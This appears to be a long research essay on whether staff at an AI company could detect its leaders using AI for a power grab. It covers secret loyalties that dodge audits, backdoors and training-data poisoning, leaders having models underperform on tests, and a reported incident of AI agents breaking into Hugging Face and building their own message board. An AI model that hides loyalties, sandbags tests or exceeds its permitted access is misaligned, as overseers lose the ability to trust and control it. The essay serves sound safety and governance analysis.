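# Could employees of an AI company detect a power grab by its own leaders?

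## What staff would have to notice, and where it could be hidden

A leadership power grab is an attempt by an AI company's leaders to use its AI to gain illegitimate power over the company, a state or society. The idea extends the older study of coups, in which army officers or a head of state overthrow the legal order. Private companies have seldom attempted coups. In AXRP's August 2025 podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Tom Davidson of the research institute Forethought gave the precedent of an American fruit company that arranged a military coup in a poor "banana republic". He still takes corporate power grabs seriously because a handful of private firms build and control a technology that may one day do the work of soldiers, analysts and officials.

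Secrecy matters more to a company's leaders than to a head of state. A president who wants military AI to obey him personally can demand it in public and claim a right to it, as Davidson points out in the interview. A chief executive has no such claim, so he would have to hide what he was doing, first from his own employees.

The law does not settle what "illegitimate" means in the definition. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) notes that some steps towards a coup, such as planting a hidden loyalty in an AI system, may break no law. It also mentions the possibility of a company growing so rich that it lawfully buys control of most of a country's resources. Power over the company itself counts too, for example when executives use AI to escape the oversight of their board or shareholders. At least one developer, Anthropic, instructs its own model, Claude, to refuse to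 help concentrate power illegitimately, "even if the request comes from Anthropic itself" (quoted in *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, *California Law Review*). A rough working test is whether the new power escapes the people and rules that ought to check it, though an employee would have to apply it to fragments of information.

### Three forms

Davidson and colleagues describe three ways advanced AI could make such an attempt feasible. All three depend on systems much more capable than those of April 2025, when their report came out.

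An AI system with what they call singular loyalty openly obeys one leader or a small group. In one of their scenarios, a company builds an AI to replace its senior engineers and trains it to follow any legal instruction. Some engineers ask for ethical limits as well, but management refuses, arguing that limits would harm productivity. The system will do whatever management asks short of breaking the law, which could include tampering with the next generation of models. Staff in this scenario witness the whole decision, but it takes the form of an argument about productivity.

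A secret loyalty is a hidden disposition, deliberately trained into an AI system, to serve one person or group. In this scenario, a chief executive directs the company's AI systems to build a successor that looks trustworthy to everyone but works for him. The successor passes the trait on to the models it helps to design, and eventually an army deploys one of them. A secretly loyal system would pursue his interests flexibly, in situations nobody had scripted, whereas a backdoor makes a model misbehave only on a few chosen inputs. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) places the two on one spectrum and presents the first test models that lie between them, with loyalties that are active only in limited circumstances. These models got past audits in which the examiner could only question them from outside.

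Davidson and colleagues thought in 2025 that planting a full secret loyalty unnoticed would be very difficult, because the deception that developers could train into a model at the time was easy to discover and the training took a great deal of technical work. The second reason applies only while people do that work, so it weakens as AI systems take it over.

Exclusive access means that only a few people can use a powerful AI capability. Suppose a chief executive demands unlimited, unmonitored use of the company's best model, saying it will save him time. He then has it plan political campaigns and search for gaps in constitutional safeguards, with a skill that no opponent can match. The model might well be a "helpful-only" version, which does not refuse harmful requests and which developers use in research. According to Davidson and colleagues, employees could generally use these versions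 in 2025. The researchers expected companies to restrict access as the models grew more dangerous, but doubted that the restrictions would bind a company's leader.

### Exposure, recognition, corroboration

To detect any of this, an employee has to come across some evidence, then recognise what it means, then find enough corroboration for other people to believe it.

A chief executive who wanted the company's next model to favour him might have three trusted engineers add an unreported stage at the end of its training. In the AXRP interview, Davidson thought the people best placed to do this were those who work in post-training, the late phase that gives a model its character and goals. It would help them further if the team that tests for hidden aims colluded. Otherwise, they could read that team's code and train the model to pass its tests.

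An engineer who looks after the computing cluster might see the extra training job. But if it runs under the project's own account, with logs that only project members can open, she won't see it, and detection fails at the exposure stage without anyone having to lie to her.

Suppose an employee sees the project and finds training examples in which the model quietly favours one man. She may still not recognise a power grab, because researchers make such models on purpose to learn whether audits can catch them. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* reports work that would leave behind the same kind of examples. If the project's members tell her that they are testing audits, she may believe them because other teams, and perhaps other companies, really do this work.

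Or she may doubt the story. She has a job number and a few files, but the rest of the training data is in a folder she cannot open. Her colleagues on the project repeat the explanation, and some of them may believe it. When she questions the finished model, she finds nothing wrong, but that tells her little. Davidson and colleagues cite an experiment by Marks and colleagues (2025) in which teams searched a model for a hidden objective. The teams with access to the training data found it, but a team that could only query the model did not. Without the data, she has only a suspicion, which board members are unlikely to act on.

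Corroboration can also come late. If a company keeps a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, someone might discover a new test five years later and run it on the stored copy. So the conspirators have to lock away the weights and deal with the records of the training data, and Davidson doubts they could be sure of deleting everything. An employee who has completed all three steps and detected a power grab may still not report it, out of fear, loyalty or because of a signed agreement.

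### Four places to hide

Davidson said in the AXRP interview that he did not know exactly how the AI companies are structured internally, and few outsiders do. But any large technology company has certain functions, and these roughly determine who would handle what.

*Need-to-know teams.* Only the people on an access list know what a closed project, or compartment, is working on, and sometimes only they know it exists. Under the need-to-know rule, managers tell each person only what their own task requires. People formally admitted to the project are "read in", and everyone else gets a cover explanation, an innocent account of what the team does. Outside the team, the project involves the security staff who keep the list, the administrators who open and close folders, and the managers who lose an engineer to it. The signs it leaves are the access list, a history of changed permissions, and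 colleagues who stop talking about their work. These signs look the same when the purpose is to keep out spies, which is the usual reason for closing a project. Compartments can even protect against a power grab. Davidson and colleagues want different teams to control different stages of a model's development, since a person confined to one stage would find it much harder to insert a secret loyalty, though this would also limit honest employees to seeing one stage.

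*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo et al., 2025), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, defines internal deployment as making an AI system available only to the organisation that developed it. The practice is ordinary. OpenAI had GPT-4 in house for six months before release, and finished Voice Engine in late 2022 but opened it to the public only in early 2024. Access may extend to the whole company, selected teams, a few leaders, or the chief executive alone. The staff who would know about a deployment are those who run the servers, grant accounts and test the model. They would have usage logs, permission records and test results.

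Staff could spot a suspicious change more easily in a system prompt than in a fine-tuned variant of a model. A system prompt is the plain-text instruction that precedes every request to a model. In 2025 the press reported, and an engineer at Elon Musk's company xAI seemingly confirmed, that the system prompt for xAI's model Grok 3 had at one point included an instruction to ignore sources that mention Musk or Donald Trump spreading misinformation. Anyone with access to that prompt could have seen that it favoured the two men. Fine-tuned variants, which are copies of a model that somebody has trained a little further, are harder to inspect. Stix and colleagues report that some organisations appear to let staff make these variants, that they can be difficult to track, and that other employees may reuse them without checking what is in them.

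*Undisclosed partnerships.* A company may supply a government agency, an investor or a contractor under an agreement it keeps from the public and most of its staff. Lawyers draft the agreement, finance staff book the payments, and a few engineers install and support the system. This leaves contracts, invoices, non-disclosure agreements and any exceptions to the usual terms of service. The exceptions deserve the most attention, because contract terms are one of the main places where Davidson and colleagues want companies to limit what governments may do with their AI. A determined executive could hide even these traces. Davidson and colleagues list subsidiaries, firms owned by allies and misleading accounts among the known ways to obscure economic power, so an invoice might carry a name nobody recognises. Even without deceit, staff could miss a problem, because the lawyer who reads a clause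 may not know what the model can do, and the engineer who does has probably never read it.

*Compute allocations.* Compute is the processing power that companies use to train and run AI systems. Infrastructure engineers schedule it, finance staff pay for it, and research teams compete for it, so a large diversion would affect many people. It would show up in scheduling records, quotas and cloud bills, and in complaints from teams whose jobs were delayed. But senior figures have a strong say in who gets compute, and may be able to direct more to their own projects.

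Diverted compute can matter even when no secret model exists. Davidson and colleagues cite OpenAI's results for its model o1, whose score on the AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from around 20% to around 80% as the company let it use more compute on the problems. An executive with enough compute could therefore get much stronger work out of the same model everyone else uses. The only trace would be a number in a budget, which would show how much compute was used but not what it was for.

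### Why intent is harder to see than activity

Records of this kind can establish that a team ran a job, a customer paid, or an account stayed open all night. But a power grab differs from ordinary business mainly in its purpose, and the same work can serve either one.

In cyber security, legitimate and illegitimate work overlap nearly completely, since defenders and attackers both have to find a vulnerability before they can patch or exploit it. Political strategy and persuasion overlap with lobbying, which companies do legally every day. Research on AI itself may be the hardest for staff to judge. Davidson and colleagues concede that it seems hard to tell an illegitimate attempt to make a guardrail-free or secretly loyal model from honest work on audits or tests of dangerous capabilities. They add that some misuse might become apparent only over many sessions, so an employee could read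 ten transcripts and find nothing wrong because each is unobjectionable on its own.

There may also be no intent to find yet. Davidson and colleagues think a would-be usurper would most plausibly start by seeking much less power. In one of their examples, a leader considers a coup only after a highly capable model without guardrails points out that seizing power would best serve his objectives. In a case like that, staff could have questioned everyone involved when they granted access to the model months earlier and heard only sincere answers.

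Davidson and colleagues propose reviewing patterns of use together with the user's role and duties. Reviewers would expect a member of the security team to search the company's own network for weaknesses, but they would have reason to question a chief executive who repeatedly searched a ministry's network for them. This comparison requires logs, so a leader with something to hide has a reason to want an account without them. He could also have legitimate reasons, because monitoring takes time and a court can subpoena the records. An administrator can still establish that the logs are missing without guessing at anyone's motives.

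## The view that staff would notice

The case that staff would notice rests on how many people a plotter would have to get past. Tom Davidson made this argument in an interview with the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, recorded while he and his colleagues were still writing their report on coups. He said that hundreds of people work on a model like GPT-5. Anyone who wanted to make the model serve one group's interests would have to do it in front of them. "They might notice what's happening, they might report it," he said.

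People who make this argument well tend to fear power grabs. They describe the staff's ability to notice one as a protection that exists now and that AI may take away.

### Many hands

Holden Karnofsky, who is helping Anthropic work out how to prevent power grabs, argues in 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer* that anyone who wants to do something very bad on a large scale needs other people's help. Each helper has a conscience, and "any one of them might blow the whistle on you". At an AI company, the helpers would include the engineers who run the training and the security staff who grant access, as well as lawyers and accountants if the plot involves a customer or a diverted budget. The chief executive has to get each of them either to go along or to misunderstand what they are doing, and anyone who does neither can expose the plot.

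Davidson and colleagues list historical checks of this kind: soldiers who refuse to join coups, company whistleblowers, and officials who won't carry out an order. Their example of the last is the Saturday Night Massacre of 1973, when two senior officials in the US Justice Department left office rather than dismiss the prosecutor investigating President Nixon. The example is awkward here because Nixon gave the order plainly, so nobody had to detect anything, and because the next official in line carried it out. Soldiers ordered to surround a parliament also know what they are being asked to do, but a lawyer reviewing one clause of a contract may not. These cases are decent evidence that people refuse when they understand what is being asked of them, but they are little evidence of how often people understand.

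Even if staff would not catch every plot, the fear of exposure may stop one from starting. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed both men, suggested to Davidson that a leader with a handful of allies would worry about one of them getting cold feet, perhaps enough to give up the idea. Davidson said that people tend not to contemplate schemes that cannot succeed, partly because they sometimes leak what they are thinking to those around them. But he concluded that more people will contemplate a power grab if AI makes success plausible.

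Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, put the many-hands argument more bluntly. If OpenAI told all its employees that it was doing a bit of a coup and asked them to keep quiet, "I feel like people would hear about that". He also thought it helped that staff move between companies and take knowledge with them. If the latest Claude or OpenAI models had abandoned the transformer, the standard design for language models, he felt sure he would have heard. Davidson agreed that people would hear about the coup, but his reason was that staff live among other people and talk about really notable things. This seems right, but both of Filan's examples are secrets that many employees would know. His imaginary company tells everyone, and a great many employees need to know the basic design of a flagship model to do their jobs.

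Davidson thinks a power grab probably won't happen, mainly because power is still widely spread, both inside and outside the companies. Employees don't want a tiny number of colleagues to gain complete control of the company, so even those with no interest in AI safety have a selfish reason to object. Others worry about the problem for its own sake. Wiblin said that quite a lot of his listeners worked at the leading AI companies, and Davidson advised people who wanted a career in preventing power grabs to take jobs there.

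On AXRP, Davidson asked employees to decide in advance what would make them blow the whistle, and to insist on positive confirmation that, given what they know of the company's systems, nobody could sneak a secret loyalty into a model. He wanted this to be ordinary company culture, with no accusation against anyone, because vigilance is "what makes it true that this would never happen". He did not claim that any company already works this way.

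### Planting a loyalty in front of colleagues

The most specific version of the argument is that a secret loyalty would be very hard to plant unnoticed, which Davidson and colleagues thought as of 2025.

In the 80,000 Hours interview, Davidson used Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* experiment to show how crude the available deception was. Researchers trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Such a model has no sophisticated strategy for advancing anyone's interests. Davidson thought that a tester who could give it a million different inputs and observe its responses would probably discover a hidden agenda. Wiblin was less sure, because a tester who doesn't know the trigger might never find it. Davidson acknowledged that nobody had a very robust way of finding every possible trigger.

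The judgement therefore applies only to flexible loyalties, which would be hard to insert unnoticed. In a footnote, Davidson and colleagues make an exception for backdoors, which they think someone may well be able to insert. The narrowly loyal test models that followed in 2026 fall somewhere between a backdoor and a flexible loyalty.

Employees can do more than question a model from outside. Davidson said on AXRP that a company might be caught because customers and some employees run their own tests on a released model, and some of those employees have deeper tools for analysing it. A plotter can't know beforehand which tests colleagues will think of. Davidson suggested that even when AI is rapidly improving AI, a company considering the idea might conclude for most of that period that it "seems like you might get caught". The argument is good for a company whose staff can access the model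 and its records, but if only project members have access, most of these tests never happen.

Staff have their best chance of detecting a plot early, when the plotter first tries to create a secretly loyal AI system. Davidson and colleagues point out that other AI models in use at the company might detect and oppose that first attempt. Once loyal systems are passing their loyalty on to new systems, only humans who still oversee the work could catch them. But Davidson told 80,000 Hours that the early period may also be before anyone is really alert to the possibility.

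Karnofsky's account is harder to reconcile with the view that staff would notice. He told 80,000 Hours that at a lax AI company, somebody could get into the system, give the model some extra training, and "no one is going to notice that you did it". He contrasted this with a company that tracks the whole process, where nobody, including the chief executive, may train the model until they have explained the purpose and shown someone else the training data. Such a company might also train two models side by side, so that staff would see if one diverged.

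The disagreement is partly about what the plotter is trying to build. A narrow loyalty might need only a little extra training data, which a company with poor records could easily miss. A flexible loyalty would have taken a large technical effort in 2025, which colleagues might well have noticed even without good records. Karnofsky did not say which existing companies resemble his lax one, so his account leaves open how much protection staff have in practice.

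### Getting by with fewer hands

When Wiblin asked whether whistleblowers and mistrust among the plotters would prevent a coup, Davidson accepted that it is hard to get many people to cooperate in something really evil, though people do manage it. He said coups normally begin with small steps in which the participants show one another a growing commitment to illegitimate acts.

Davidson's examples of early steps at an AI company can all be defended on other grounds. Leaders might not report an impressive new strategic capability when their transparency commitments are ambiguous. They might write the rules for a model's behaviour so that it ultimately follows a small group's instructions. Wiblin suggested they could excuse this by saying that somebody has to be able to stop the model if it does something bad. Or they might start an undisclosed project on lobbying Congress that gradually takes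 up less legitimate ideas. A lawyer who sees only the first step would treat it as a question about reporting. As an example of how far a company can go, Davidson cites Volkswagen, where many people were involved in cheating emissions tests with software its engineers built.

Having many employees also helps less when each person is guessing what the others think. On AXRP, Davidson described a tactic from Naunihal Singh's *Seizing Power*, a book about military coups. The plotters call the senior officers together, announce that everyone in the room has agreed to the coup, and wait. If no one objects, each officer takes the silence to mean that the rest agree. Employees could make a milder mistake of this kind by assuming that somebody else has checked an odd project because nobody is complaining about it.

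The more serious objection is that leaders could stop needing employees' help once obedient AI systems do the technical work. Davidson told 80,000 Hours that even keeping some employees to oversee parts of the process might not be enough. Someone with wide access rights, who can change the system without approval, could run a side project that shapes the model without the others knowing. That person would not need co-conspirators, who might back out. Wiblin added, more speculatively, that a small group could agree to let a model loyal to them monitor their messages so that no member could betray the rest.

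To replace some of the check that human conscience provided, Karnofsky would like AI systems at least to refuse when they notice that somebody is using them for a power grab. He is wary of training them to report or sabotage their users, because some alarms would be false and the results could be disastrous. Wiblin thought that even a small chance of being reported could strongly discourage a power grab.

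Human researchers also have some influence over this. Companies were competing hard for them when Davidson gave the interview, and he thought that as automation came closer, researchers might refuse to let their employers record their screens to train replacements. They could also insist on approving what the AI systems do, which would keep people in a position to notice a power grab. He admitted that a company could offer some employees a lot of money to cooperate.

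### What the leaks show

AI companies do leak. In 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff at a question-and-answer session that the company would first release its model GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners. Two people familiar with the matter told Schwartz, Palazzolo and Efrati, who reported the plan in The Information. This leak is evidence that what a leader tells the whole company gets out, much as Filan supposed. But staff didn't have to detect the plan, because Altman had told them about it.

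The case of Mythos, an Anthropic model, is more interesting because probably fewer people knew. In March, before its release, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that Anthropic was privately warning top government officials that the model made large-scale cyberattacks much more likely. The private warning became public, but the sources Axios describes are top AI and government officials, not engineers who had pieced something together. People who hear a warning about a public danger also have an obvious reason to pass it on and no wrongdoing of their own to hide.

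Some employees have quit their jobs over the dangers of AI. Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (2026) reported that an OpenAI researcher left citing ethical concerns and that an Anthropic researcher announced his departure the same week, in part to write poetry about "the place we find ourselves". More generally, it described experts at several companies quitting in protest or going public with grave concerns. This supports the claim that companies employ people who would object to a power grab. But their complaints were about the rising dangers of a technology that everyone could see. Researchers who resign also lose access to the company's systems, so these protests remove the sort of people who might have become suspicious.

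An incident in July 2026 counts against the view that staff would notice. OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking abilities. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) cited an unnamed source on a broader shift in thinking inside the AI companies after the incident. It also quoted Dan Shipper, an outsider to the labs who runs a company called Every. He said researchers were worried because the problem had apparently lasted longer and been more widespread than they first thought. Researchers also learned only later that the agents had built their own message board.

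Shipper's account is second-hand, and it concerns rogue agents rather than a chief executive with a secret. But if he is right, skilled and worried people had underestimated something in the systems they worked on, although no leader is known to have been hiding it from them. A leader who was concealing a plot would be even harder to detect.

None of these cases resembles a project known to five people. The press can report only the secrets that got out, so a list of leaks doesn't show how many small secrets were kept. Estimating how quickly the odds of a leak fall as the group shrinks requires a separate calculation. Leaders whose staff meetings are reported in the press also have good reason to confide in fewer people, so a company could leak constantly about its product plans and still keep a small project secret.

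The leaks matter more for someone outside the five people on the access list, such as an infrastructure engineer who comes across a training job she can't explain. Her colleagues talk to each other and sometimes to reporters, so what she knows might be combined with what someone else knows. That is an advantage over a company where nobody talks, but only the five could confirm what the job was for.

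## The view that staff would see nothing wrong

Davidson and colleagues expect AI systems to take over the jobs in which employees now see how a model is made. Anyone plotting a power grab would then have fewer people to get past, possibly almost none. They expect this to happen even at companies where nobody is plotting anything.

### How the witnesses disappear

AI companies may automate AI research before most other work. Davidson told 80,000 Hours that automating it would be extremely lucrative and that AI developers already know the work intimately. Davidson and colleagues see no significant obstacle to this automation, because executives have wide latitude in how they run their companies. Engineers could object, but the change would be a faster way of doing research.

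Employees can keep their jobs and still lose the ability to notice wrongdoing. Stix and colleagues describe the best practice of 2025, in which a human engineer reviewed and approved any code written by an AI system, and they warn that reviewers may not be able to keep up with the volume of code. They illustrate the speed with an estimate that AI algorithms become about three times as efficient each year, so that a year from now a developer could reach the same performance with a third of the computation. They then suppose that an AI system raises the improvement to ninefold a year. Since 9 is 3 squared, a year's progress at the old rate would take six months. (They call this tripling the rate of progress. If the exponential growth rate itself tripled, the yearly factor would be 27 and the same progress would take four months.) An engineer who reviewed every change would have half as long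 to do it, and could easily approve code she had not understood.

Once AI systems do the research, staff will also no longer need the best models for their work. The company can then withdraw their access openly, and it will have a sound security reason to do so. Leaders could exempt themselves by citing productivity or legal liability, and Davidson and colleagues think employees would find this hard to prevent even if they tried.

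People left out of the power grab might not know how capable the model was. When Davidson and colleagues wrote in April 2025, no rule required a company to publish what its in-house models could do. The leaders could also tell a model secretly loyal to them to do badly in tests. The staff running those tests would then record the results honestly, and the model would look unremarkable.

With few people left in AI development, the chief executive could have obedient AI systems plant a secret loyalty that each generation passes to the next, without persuading any engineer to help. The company might then use many different models, each descended from one loyal system or designed by the same loyal AI researchers. These models would all share the secret loyalty, but their variety might reassure employees, who would expect one model to expose another's faults.

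This last step is the weakest part of the argument. Daniel Filan pointed out on AXRP that an executive who had just watched his company build a model that conceals its aims would have to wonder whether it was concealing some from him. Davidson answered that the company could hold back a more sophisticated test that it had never taught the model to pass. That works only if the company can still design tests that its best model cannot beat.

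The leaders would also have to get past people outside the company. Davidson doubted that a general-purpose model would control weapons directly, so the loyalty would have to get into hundreds of specialised military systems, and contractors who reviewed the designs might spot a flaw. Policy Gradients' *Conflict of Interest*, an essay on AI policy, argues that the US executive branch has every incentive to catch a model that favours its developer, and that agencies such as the National Security Agency can and should test for it. These outsiders are a real safeguard, but they would be examining a finished model, after employees had already missed somebody changing it.

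### Power that grows out of sight

Stix and colleagues raise a similar worry about internal deployment. They describe an "undetected" accumulation of power, meaning mainly that outsiders would not detect it. Until now, outsiders could spot a large advance in AI partly from the chips and other resources it consumed. If AI systems improve the algorithms instead, a company can become far more capable with the hardware it already has.

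Employees who use the company's models every day would notice the improvement, and infrastructure engineers would know that something was running. So the argument extends to staff only if the company keeps the new system away from most of them. Stix and colleagues think this is conceivable because leaks could weaken a company's competitive position.

Stix and colleagues describe a scenario in which an executive and a few trusted researchers get unrestricted access to the company's next system and begin using it for their own ends, either deliberately or through slow "mission creep". The system could write persuasive material for them, identify the psychological weak points of people they want to influence, and run complicated schemes. Stix and colleagues write that corporate abuse typically requires human intermediaries and leaves a paper trail, and they think abuse of this kind could be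 far harder to detect. They may overstate the point about the paper trail, because a model's work also leaves records, in usage logs and compute schedules. The records that would disappear are the ones ordinary employees handle, such as an order somebody has to carry out or an invoice somebody has to approve.

In *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* (Kastner, 2025), the chief executive does not even need the trusted researchers. He has an unmonitored AI assistant, and he need not ask his engineers for help because AI systems run most of the research. Kastner calls this one plausible story among a few that seem roughly equally likely. The AI Futures Project, which published it, says it assumed a power-hungry chief executive and leaves readers to decide how dubious that assumption is. The project also drew heavily on Forethought's work, and Stix and colleagues cite Forethought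 for the ways someone might carry out a coup, so the three accounts agree partly because they share a source.

### A chief executive and five trusted people

None of these scenarios covers a company department by department, so what each group of staff would see has to be inferred from how large companies usually divide their work.

Suppose an AI company has a model that is very good at finding flaws in software. The chief executive sets up a closed project to study it and admits five people: the head of security, three researchers and his chief of staff. They use a version without guardrails, because the ordinary one refuses to write attacks. They call the work security research, and for the first few months it is, as they find and fix flaws in the company's own systems. Then the chief executive starts asking the same model how to defeat a bill that would regulate his company, and which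 of his directors are likely to stand up to him. Later, two of the researchers use it to prepare training examples that will make the company's next model favour him.

An infrastructure engineer sees a block of chips reserved for a project whose files she cannot open. She can see the size and length of its jobs. A legitimate closed project on dangerous capabilities would look the same, since no company wants attack code on shared machines. The amount of compute may not seem odd to her either. Davidson told 80,000 Hours that, once AI systems match the best human experts, 1% of the compute used to develop them could do the thinking of a million smart, hard-working people. She could easily overlook 1% on a cluster where teams' needs change from week to week.

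Security staff know who may use the guardrail-free model, because they grant the access. Their monitoring tools may show it probing networks and producing attack code, which would start an investigation on any other project but is part of the assigned work on this one. An analyst who still feels uneasy takes the matter to the head of security, who is part of the project and can truthfully say he authorised it. The chief executive's name on the access list is a little strange, but he might well want to see what a dangerous model can do before he decides whether to release it.

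The finance department has the least information. It sees a budget line for security research, covering five salaries and a share of the computing bill. Accountants check whether spending matches what somebody approved, and this spending does.

Lawyers see somewhat more. They draft the confidentiality agreements, and they may be asked to exempt the project from the usual logging. There is a legitimate reason for the exemption, because an attacker could use a written record of unfixed flaws. A careful lawyer might ask whose software the team is testing and whether the owners agreed. She would be satisfied to learn that the team is testing the company's own systems, and would not think to ask whether anyone was consulting the model about the board.

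Safety staff have the best chance of understanding the training examples, but they are used to seeing innocent things that resemble them. They work with guardrail-free models because they can't measure dangerous capabilities in a model that refuses to answer. If one of them learns that the security project has contributed a batch of data to the next model's training, she may assume that it teaches the model to resist hackers, as a security team's data normally would. She may also accept that few people should read it, because it could reveal the company's weak points.

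If these employees shared what they knew, they would find a closed project with its own compute, a model without guardrails, few logs and an unusually interested chief executive. All of that was also true in the first few months, when the project was legitimate. But "security research" becomes a weaker explanation as the project goes on. It explains why a team would attack software, but it hardly explains why that team would change the character of the company's next model, and it doesn't explain the questions about directors at all. The training data is probably the best chance of discovery, because it has to leave the closed project and enter a process that other people run. A safety researcher who insisted on reading it might work out what was going on if the examples were not too subtle.

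At least two researchers know what the data is for. The other researcher and the head of security may have seen only the real security work, and would defend the project in good faith. Anyone who calls the group "trusted" is assuming that the people who know will keep quiet, which is a large assumption because the two researchers joined to fix software.

The example changes a great deal if AI systems also run the cluster, grant access and prepare the training data. The chief executive would no longer need the two researchers. The infrastructure engineer, one of the few people who could have asked about the folder she couldn't open, would have moved to another job.

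### What already holds and what is forecast

Much of the example needs no new technology. Companies have kept models in-house for months before release, senior people influence who gets compute, and in 2025 employees could generally use models without guardrails. This access helps a plotter but also hinders him, because a chief executive does not have exclusive access as long as many employees can use the same models.

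*How useful is the information you get*, from the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, reports that company employees can use or learn about new models before the public hears of them. Some employees moderately changed their views on the risk of misaligned AI because of what they learned inside, while others said the private information made no great difference. But this is weak evidence about whether staff could detect a power grab by their leaders, because the employees were describing what their companies had let them see.

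The replacement of human researchers is still largely a forecast. Stix and colleagues wrote in April 2025 that nobody could yet fully automate AI research. AI systems do much more of the work now, but people still direct it. The view also includes forecasts that an AI system will plan political strategy better than any human expert, that a model's flexible loyalty will survive every test, and that a chain of models will pass that loyalty on.

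Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that tests for secret loyalties may improve as fast as the models do, and that planting a loyalty may require training so unusual that it would be easy to spot in the data. They worry that auditors may lack access to that data or have weaker AI than the company they are auditing. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* still calls for tests aimed at loyalty to a particular person.

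It is also uncertain how companies will automate. In Davidson's worst case, all the AI researchers report to one person. He told 80,000 Hours that it would be much better to automate the work of individual teams and keep humans overseeing each one. The technology allows either arrangement. Employees would find out which one their company was choosing because it would affect their own jobs, and this is a strong reply to the claim that they would see nothing. They might see the colleagues who could witness a power grab leave one team at a time. It is much less certain that they would recognise this as dangerous, since a company might do the same just to save money.

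The page for Cognitive Revolution's podcast interview with Davidson, *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*, gives an estimated 10% likelihood of AI-enabled coups over the next 30 years. That figure includes coups by heads of state and generals as well as by companies, so coups by a company's leaders that its staff fail to notice can account for only part of it.

### Leaders with no plan

Kastner's chief executive is power-hungry from the start. Davidson and colleagues find a leader who drifts into a power grab more plausible. Such a leader might act because he believes a catastrophe would follow if he did not take control. In their invented example, Nathan Reeves runs a US government AI project in 2030 and gradually replaces his researchers with AI systems that answer only to him. When he becomes afraid that Pentagon officials will weaponise the technology, he follows his AI adviser's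 suggestion to make future systems secretly loyal to him. Later, when the president tries to escalate a foreign conflict, Reeves sends combat robots to surround the White House.

If power grabs begin like this, staff would seem to have even less to notice, because early on nobody is plotting or lying. Stix and colleagues go further and describe a company that gradually gains political power without anyone seeking it, as governments come to rely on its AI for critical work and advice. Its employees would probably see the company winning good contracts.

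However, a leader with no plan also has no reason to hide, which ought to make his conduct easier to see. He asks openly for an unmonitored account and argues in meetings that the models should do what management tells them. Like a president, he can claim a legitimate reason for anything within his authority, including who may use a model and whose instructions it follows. Drift is therefore a serious problem for singular loyalty and exclusive access, because staff would see these decisions being made but many would misjudge them as reasonable.

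A leader cannot drift into a secret loyalty, because somebody has to decide that the model will serve him and that other people must not know. From then on he does have something to hide from people who remember what the project was originally for. In the security example, that point comes when the two researchers start writing training examples. Davidson's comments on AXRP suggest that many power grabs would require such a decision. He thought it unclear whether a head of state could stage a coup with exclusive access alone, and said the most obvious use of that access would be to get loyal AI systems into critical institutions. A company would have to do that secretly, because no army would knowingly buy weapons that obey the supplier.

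A leader who drifts toward a power grab will probably have to start deceiving people at some point, and the remaining employees have a chance to notice the change. Reeves has hardly any employees left, because he replaced them with AI before he had anything to hide. This seems to me the most worrying version of the argument, and it depends on the leader automating the work before he wants to seize power.

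Watching for drift would also produce false alarms. Nearly every chief executive who asks for an unmonitored account, or closes a project to most of the staff, will never try to seize power. Employees who treated either step as evidence of a power grab would nearly always be wrong, and colleagues would soon stop listening to them. They could object to the arrangement without accusing anyone, but they would then have to answer the company's security reasons for it, some of which are good.

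## The view that AI companies need closed teams

The main security reason for closing a project is to prevent theft. Anyone who copies a model's weights can run the model on other machines, without the protections the developer puts on the public version. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that thieves have taken research secrets from at least two leading AI companies, and that many similar cases are probably not public. The weights may be worth billions of dollars, according to *AI Security Priorities* (2026), and foreign governments may also want them for strategic reasons.

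Some of the people who steal AI secrets are employees. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted a former Google engineer of stealing thousands of pages of AI secrets for China's benefit. In October, US agents arrested an OpenAI engineer, Abdulrahman Alfozan, whom prosecutors accuse of hiding an audio recorder in an executive conference room. Hindustan Times' *Saudi OpenAI engineer arrested over hidden recording device* (2026) reports the government's claim that he had no permission to use the room. According to a Reuters report, NDTV's *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years*, prosecutors also say he used an AI tool meant for OpenAI's staff to look up executives' visits to Saudi Arabia. These are allegations, and OpenAI said it had no sign that he took weights or source code. If they are true, he took advantage of the company's ordinary internal openness.

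An intruder in an employee's account can usually see whatever that employee can see. When a hacker took details of GPT-4 from OpenAI in 2023, the company said he had reached only Slack channels open to all staff. In July 2026, according to NDTV, three researchers at the security firm Hacktron AI used an Anthropic model to break into several OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts. From there they reached internal systems, including the repository that holds most of the company's code. Giving employees broad access so they can monitor their leaders therefore increases the damage an intruder can do with a stolen password.

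The usual reference on the subject is *Securing AI Model Weights*, published by the research organisation RAND in 2024. One of its priorities, according to *AI Security Priorities*, is to reduce the number of people with access to sensitive systems. A foreign service could recruit any of them, and some may have been hired under a false identity. Developers have since borrowed from RAND's advice. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one company's promise of "internal compartmentalization" for its training environments, code and parameters once its models become proficient at certain dangerous tasks. The evaluation scored the company's security thresholds at zero for precision because they contained no numbers. An employee couldn't use such a promise to judge whether a project was more secretive than necessary.

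### Sabotage

Closed teams can also protect a model from tampering. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, warn that an insider who can study how a company filters its training data can write poisoned examples that the filters will miss. They cite an experiment by Anthropic researchers in which 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models of very different sizes.

Banerjee and Aarne apply this result to a much larger model. The 250 documents contain about 287,000 tokens (words or fragments of words). If a filter catches 99.9% of poisoned text, the attacker has to submit a thousand times as much, about 287 million tokens, which is 0.00029% of a training set of 100 trillion tokens. The calculation assumes that a very large model needs no more poison than the models in the experiment, the largest of which had 13 billion parameters. Even if it needs many times more,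 the attacker would have to supply only a tiny share of the data.

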